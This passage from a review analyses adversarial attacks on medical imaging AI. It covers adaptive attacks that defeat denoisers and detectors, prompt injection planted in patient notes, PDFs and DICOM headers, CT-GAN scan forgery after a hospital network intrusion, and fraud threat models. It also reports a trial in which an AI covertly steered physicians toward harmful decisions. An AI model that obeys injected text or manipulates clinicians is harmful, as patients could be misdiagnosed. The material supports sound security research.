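None of the chest X-ray experiments above computed such a guarantee. The closest is MedRDF, a 2022 method that Ashraf and colleagues describe in their literature review. It also takes a majority vote over noisy copies. They list a best result of 91.4%, but that figure measures performance against particular attacks rather than a guarantee. Gabriel and Yusuf write that theory has shown smoothing defences to be ineffective. Judging by its title, the work they cite for this is about a provable defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make language models break their rules.

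### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that relies on secrecy can fail once an attacker learns of it. The classic example is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which completely defeated a defence that had withstood earlier attacks. Researchers therefore want an *adaptive* evaluation, in which the attack targets the whole defended system.

An attacker can often adapt to a defence easily. If a denoiser *D* cleans the image before a classifier *f* reads it, the attacker treats *f*(*D*(*x*)) as one network and calculates the gradient through both parts. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies at each step. Against a detector that flags images whose score shifts when noise is added, this would favour an image whose score changes too little to raise an alarm, such as from 0.20 to 0.22. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, as with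 a random forest, the attacker can use a query-based method or a substitute that has one.

| Study | Defence | Clean images tested with the defence? | Attack aimed at the defended system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Training with dual normalisation | Yes | Apparently, with PGD |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | Adversarial training, RTDA | Yes | Yes, with PGD |
| Pal and colleagues | Smoothing, JPEG, training | No | Not stated |
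| Gabriel and Yusuf | Smoothing, voting | No | No |
| Kansal and colleagues | Denoiser | No | No |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Autoencoder | No | No |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Noise detector | Yes, as false alarms | No |
| Chahid and colleagues | Statistical detector | Yes, as false alarms | No |
| Joel and colleagues | Detectors, training | Only mixed with attacked images | Not for the detectors; unclear for training |

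The detectors with the highest scores in these studies were not tested against attackers trying to evade them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody could craft an adaptive attack on their method, because noise destroys information, but they did not try to craft one. Chahid and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knew the convolutional network but not the rest of the system, and that adaptive attacks are possible but require more computation.

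Ashraf and colleagues' review describes a 2021 attack by Yao and colleagues that is designed to evade detectors by disguising an attacked image's features inside the network. According to the review, it worked on X-rays and photographs of the retina. Nobody has shown that it would defeat the two detectors from 2026, which check for different traces. Still, adversarial training currently has the best support for chest X-rays, because it is the only defence here that was tested against attacks calculated on the defended network.

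### Safeguards for assistants that read text

None of these defences stops a readable sentence from misleading a VLM. A false note in a patient's record changes no pixels, and a printed instruction can remain legible after smoothing or compression.

The simplest safeguard is to treat words in an image or record as untrusted. The assistant may report them but should not obey them or accept them as proof of a finding. Researchers have tested part of this safeguard. In Lee and colleagues' chest X-ray benchmark, GPT-5.5 was harder to mislead when instructed to prefer the image. Making a model describe what it saw before giving a verdict did not protect it in the surgical video experiment.

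Removing the text can at best restore a model's image-only accuracy. Judging by GPT-5.5's results in the same benchmark, deleting every preliminary note would raise accuracy by about 20 points when the note was false and lower it by about 40 when it was true. It would therefore raise average accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the notes were false.

Removing printed words from the X-ray itself should lose less useful information, provided the software keeps the marker for left or right. A program could find the words and paint over them, but it might miss faint letters that the VLM can still read. None of the chest X-ray experiments described earlier measured how well this works.

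Checking the answer against the image is also still a proposal. One version runs the assistant twice, with and without the accompanying text, and alerts the doctor if the answers differ. GPT-5.5's results suggest that this would cause many false alarms, because a correct note changed its answer in at least 40% of cases. Another version checks whether a separate classifier, which never receives the text, also detects the reported pneumothorax. That could catch a false note, but an attacker who altered the pixels might fool both models.

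Verifying an image's origin is a defence that does not require knowing what an attack looks like. The X-ray machine would calculate a short code from the file and sign it with a secret key, and the AI software would check the signature before reading the image. Even a slight change to one pixel would make the check fail. A hospital could sign the reports in a retrieval archive in the same way. None of the attack studies tested such a system. Signatures also cannot detect tampering that happens before signing, a false statement by someone with permission to write in the record, or a genuine report attached to the wrong patient. Legitimate edits, such as adding a radiologist's arrow or compressing the file, would require new signatures.

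## Could these attacks be carried out in a hospital?

In most of the experiments above, the attacker starts with the exact image the network will read, and no doctor looks at the X-ray afterwards. An attacker in a hospital would have to gain access to the image or the patient's record. The change would then have to work even after the software prepared the image, and a doctor would have to act on the wrong answer. Someone who could do all this might have a simpler way to cause the same harm or collect the same money.

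### The case from billing fraud

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine is an unusually attractive target because so much money depends on diagnoses. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals *upcode*, or choose the billing code that pays most, so insurers demand test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would one day also demand an AI's confirmation of certain diagnoses, which would let anyone who could change the AI's answer change who gets paid.

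Their main example is a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required an AI to approve each operation from a photograph of the skin, the dermatologist could have altered the photographs to get approval. A chest X-ray offers a similar opportunity, because a positive result can justify a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which pay more than the X-ray.

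Insurers have the opposite incentive. If they had to cover any patient whose disease an AI had confirmed, they could save money by making mild cases look negative. A drug company could make tumours appear to shrink during a trial. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study that put the median revenue from a new cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.

A fraudster could avoid this calculation by submitting another patient's X-ray. But X-rays are almost as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones or search for images already submitted. The patient's own X-ray with small pixel changes would pass both checks. Finlayson and colleagues add that a careful attacker would choose borderline cases, on which specialists often disagree, so that a human reviewer could not easily prove the AI's answer was wrong.

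### Why attack the AI at all?

The dermatologist, however, committed the fraud without attacking any AI. Changing a billing code is much easier than changing 50,000 pixels. So is changing a written report, and someone who can alter an X-ray inside a hospital's systems can often alter the report as well. The scenarios with the most money at stake were also forecasts, because they required insurers or drug regulators to rely on an AI's output. Han and colleagues still described both uses as future possibilities in 2021. In the hospitals and clinics described earlier, the AI's output goes to a doctor.

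Small pixel changes are also poorly suited to fraud if a person may later look at the image. If a claimant alters a normal X-ray so that an AI reports pneumonia, an expert who opens the file will still see healthy lungs, and the claim will probably fail. *Jekyll* (2021) instead proposes visible changes that mislead both a medical professional and a machine-learning model.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* favored small changes to images partly because realistic forgeries were hard to make in 2020. That reason looks much weaker after the 2026 reader tests described earlier.

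The sceptics are therefore largely right about fraud with small pixel changes, at least while people still make the decisions. Bortsova and colleagues say developers should worry if users have a reason to manipulate the system's output and can alter its input without anyone noticing. A tool that only reorders a radiologist's worklist barely meets the first condition. The Singapore clinic comes closer, because its doctors can act on a "normal" rating before a radiologist reads the X-ray. But nobody is paid for a false "normal" rating, so an attacker there would have to want to harm a patient.

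Sceptics can also question whether the experiments are realistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of how researchers test medical language models, classified the study of hidden instructions in cancer images as not resembling real use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how often a model fails in ordinary work. It is too broad as an objection to security research, since every deliberate attack involves misrepresentation.

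### Who could do it, and what would be easier?

| Attacker | Motive | Likely access | Knowledge of the AI | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent provider | Payment for unneeded treatment | Its own patients' images | The product's name, perhaps a way to submit test images | Change the billing code or the report |
| Fraudulent claimant | Disability or injury payment | A copy of the claimant's own scan | Little | Submit a forged image or another person's |
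| Insider | Revenge, bribery, harm to a patient | Hospital network and records | Which product the hospital uses, but rarely its weights | Edit the report or the patient's notes |
| Extortionist | Ransom | Hospital network, often after a phishing email | None | Encrypt the hospital's files |
| Outsider who can only submit files | Any of the above | Discs, referral letters, PDFs | None for simple text, a good substitute model for pixels | Give the doctor a false history |

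The *provider* is best placed to carry out a pixel attack, because it produces the images and can see the AI's answers. But it would still lack the network's weights, and a search that uses only the answers can take thousands of attempts. The one-pixel attack described earlier used up to 10,000 for each image. The Singapore clinic processed 587 X-rays in about ten weeks, so 10,000 extra submissions would equal more than three years of its work. A supplier that monitored its servers would almost certainly notice them, but it would not see them if the provider ran its own offline copy of the software.

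A *claimant* needs far less to carry out an attack. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe someone who buys disability insurance, fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to the resulting scan. They expect this person to target a small clinic because it would be easier to break into than a hospital. The claimant would use a forgery because the scan has to convince a doctor as well as a machine.

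Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks in healthcare to internal threats. A staff member who wanted to hurt a patient could edit the patient's allergy record or a radiologist's report without knowing anything about neural networks. The advantage of altering the image instead is that the radiologist will then write the false report in good faith.

An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends reports that Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described a similar threat at a 2026 congress. The attacker would corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files, leaving staff unable to tell them from the genuine ones. This could cause more fear than encrypting the files, but it would be a less reliable way to make money, because a hospital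 with an untouched backup could find the changes by comparing the files. Criminals already have a working method in ransomware, which entered Ireland's health service through a phishing email in 2021 and shut down its computer systems across the country. Recovery took months.

The *outsider* has the least access but also needs the least skill if the attack uses text. Patients and outside doctors sometimes bring scans to a hospital on a DVD, and referral letters arrive as PDFs. According to Behrends, Brendan Kelly, a radiology fellow in London, warns that PDFs can contain prompt injections and that DICOM headers, the text fields stored with each image, are a particular weak point. The risk arises only if the assistant reads those fields or documents. For AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, Kelly advises that after an agent reads untrusted content, its permissions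 be reduced to those of whoever wrote it.

### A forged scan inside a hospital network

Mirsky and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that an attacker could reach medical images inside a working hospital, but they used CT scans rather than chest X-rays.

With a hospital's permission, researchers tested the security of its radiology department without the staff knowing. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then went to the CT scanner's room and connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between the scanner's workstation and the PACS. They had glued the scanner manufacturer's logo to the device, and they hid it under a floor panel. Installation took 30 seconds. They could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

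They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the images across the network twice, both times unencrypted, although one of the connections should have encrypted them. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice".

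The second half of the attack is a program called CT-GAN, which cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks the middle and fills it with either a nodule or healthy tissue, matching the surrounding anatomy. It then adds noise to hide the smoothing and pastes the cube back. The program needs no human help, so malware could run it between the scan and the diagnosis.

Mirsky and colleagues tested the forgeries on public scans. Three radiologists and a prize-winning lung cancer detector read 80 scans, 60 of them altered. The radiologists did not know that any scans had been altered.

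| Result that matched the forgery | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed (30 scans) | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher success rates for removal and describes the AI as completely fooled, but by these counts it still found cancer in four of the scans. On the 20 unaltered scans, the radiologists made one mistake between them in 60 readings. They agreed that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

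Warning the radiologists helped only a little. In a second test of 20 scans, they knew about the attack and had to find the forgeries, but added cancers still deceived them in 60% or 70% of cases and removed cancers in 87% or 90% (the paper gives two figures for each). One of the radiologists recognised all ten of a cruder set of forgeries, made by automatically pasting real nodules into healthy scans, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans as fake.

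X-ray machines also send DICOM files to a PACS, so the same network weakness can affect X-rays as well as CT scans. But the network test covered only one hospital, in 2019, and this device could not read or change images at a hospital that has since encrypted its traffic. The experiment is also weak support for concerns about adversarial examples, because an attacker in this position could deceive the radiologist directly, without knowing which AI the hospital used.

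### What a pixel change has to survive

Small pixel changes to a stored file could work only if they remained after the program shrank the image. To shrink an X-ray from 3,000 pixels across to 224, a program may average about 180 original pixels into each new one, so fine, random-looking changes would mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows this can instead brighten or darken whole blocks of pixels, so that each block becomes one altered pixel in the small copy. If the program samples a few pixels and skips the rest, the attacker needs to change only those.

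Knowing roughly what the program does may not be enough for an attacker. In the linear classifier described earlier, a change of one grey level per pixel raised the probability of pneumonia from 27% to 72%. If the product trims the border slightly differently from what the attacker expected, the grid might shift by half a block both horizontally and vertically. Each new pixel would then be an equal mixture of four blocks, only one of which carries the intended change. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the attack keeps about a quarter of its effect and the probability reaches only 38%. Reaching 50% would take about two grey levels per pixel instead of half a level. Real networks respond to neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so the attack would probably lose less of its effect.

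*Windowing* is the choice of which range of brightness to display. If software maps all 4,096 shades in a file onto 256 grey levels, each level covers 16 of the original shades. If it displays only half the range, each level covers eight, so the same alteration appears twice as large. This makes the attack stronger but also easier to see. The size of the change is hard to predict when a product adjusts the contrast separately for each X-ray.

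Compression seems to be a smaller obstacle. Basudha Pal and colleagues tested it as a defence and found that it gave the network little protection. Mirsky and colleagues note that hospitals usually don't compress medical scans.

An attacker can prepare for such uncertainty by calculating one pattern that works under many croppings and contrasts, much as Finlayson and colleagues did with their visible patch. They point out that a patch could also be added before the image is taken, for example by placing it on the lens of an eye clinic's camera. The equivalent for an X-ray would be an object in the beam, which a radiologist could see.

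Bortsova and colleagues tested the most realistic attacker in one respect, because it could neither inspect nor query the target network. Their attacks did far less damage when the substitute network shared neither the target's design nor its training images. Even that result probably overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because the experiment fed the altered images straight into the networks at 256 by 256 pixels and so omitted every loss described above.

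Their tests also show that larger changes make the attack more effective but easier to see. PGD attacks built on a substitute network trained on the same images as the target lowered the target's AUROC to 0.57 with changes of about 2.6 grey levels and to 0.45 with changes of about 7.7. Even the smaller change was faintly visible when the researchers compared the X-rays side by side, and it was easier to see than in retinal photographs or tissue slides. They concluded that an attacker without access to the target would often need to make visible changes for the attack to work well.

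The target's training history also affected how well attacks worked. Bortsova and colleagues trained some networks on only about 4,000 X-rays and attacked them using substitute networks trained on other images. When the target had started from random weights, its AUROC fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. When the target and substitute shared a design and had both started from a public network trained on photographs, the target's AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.58. This doesn't make starting from random weights a practical defence, because a hospital would not want a classifier with an AUROC of 0.64.

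Bortsova and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to use fewer standard parts and reveal less about a product's design and training data, while still publishing how they tested it. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to build a good substitute model, but also for independent researchers to find weaknesses. None of the chest X-ray attack experiments described earlier targeted a licensed product, so they don't show how much a supplier's own image preparation would weaken an attack.

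### The record of real attacks

Cyberattacks on hospitals are common. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites official counts of at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at healthcare providers in the European Union in 2024. For US healthcare in 2025, it cites official counts of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches. These figures do not separate attacks that stole or encrypted files from any that altered a diagnosis.

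Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told the magazine that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but nobody can check that claim without published data.

The lack of a published case is some evidence that image tampering is rare, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of published ransomware cases would be. Staff notice ransomware at once because their computers stop working, but a single altered X-ray could pass for an ordinary AI error.

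In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues used a public search engine to find 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers reachable from the internet. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. These counts are stronger evidence of a privacy risk than of a risk of false diagnoses, because being able to download an image does not mean being able to replace it. But a security researcher had already shown that some web portals let an intruder modify a patient's scans as well as view them.

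### Would the doctor catch the error?

A wrong answer from the AI harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. The most alarming evidence that doctors will do so comes from a medRxiv preprint of October 2026, in which 225 physicians from 42 countries assessed written cases of patients in neurological intensive care, with help from a conversational AI. The same model worked under two sets of instructions. One told it to follow expert consensus and the other to steer the physician towards harmful choices without being noticed. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, reports the results:

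| Outcome | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians whom the adversarial AI misled, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. Experience did not clearly protect physicians from the manipulation.

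The attacker in this trial had far more power than one who alters an X-ray, because whoever wrote the model's instructions controlled the whole conversation. The AI could tailor its arguments to each case, whereas altered pixels or a planted sentence would usually produce one wrong finding. This difference may be smaller for an assistant that writes full reports, since after a pixel attack GPT-4.1 described false signs of disease that fitted its false diagnosis.

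Doctors do better when the advice is merely bad. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions and an AI that often performed poorly on such cases. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. They clearly overruled much of the bad advice, but still missed the best treatment in nearly half of the decisions.

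AI errors can mislead even doctors who have been trained about AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, its suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

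None of these three experiments used chest X-rays. A radiologist can compare an AI's claim with the X-ray, which is a more direct check than a physician has on an argument about treatment. This check is strongest when an attack has changed the AI's answer but not the visible anatomy. It is much weaker when the doctor isn't a radiologist, and it fails if the attacker has forged the image.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

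Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples. AI that is part of a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

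A US law that took effect in March 2023 requires companies seeking permission to sell an internet-capable medical device to give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which is not binding, also names data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that a company should consider.

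*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) for hospitals and radiology practices. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it appeared on 6 August 2025 and is meant to replace a 2019 practice parameter. The guidelines were a topic at SIIM's 2026 meeting. The paper warns that AI and other software can create weak points. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* lists its main advice, including several layers of administrative, physical and technical protection, regular drills and continuing staff training. This is professional advice, with no date on which it takes legal effect. ACR has also approved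 its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which includes a framework for monitoring how well a tool performs in use.

Ordinary security of this kind would have stopped much of what Mirsky and colleagues did, including entering through an unlocked door. It would do little against a claimant who brings a forged scan on a disc, or a doctor who alters images before sending them to an insurer. The European and American rules put more of the burden on the manufacturer, but neither sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. Each company therefore has to decide which attackers its product should withstand and persuade an assessor that the choice was reasonable.
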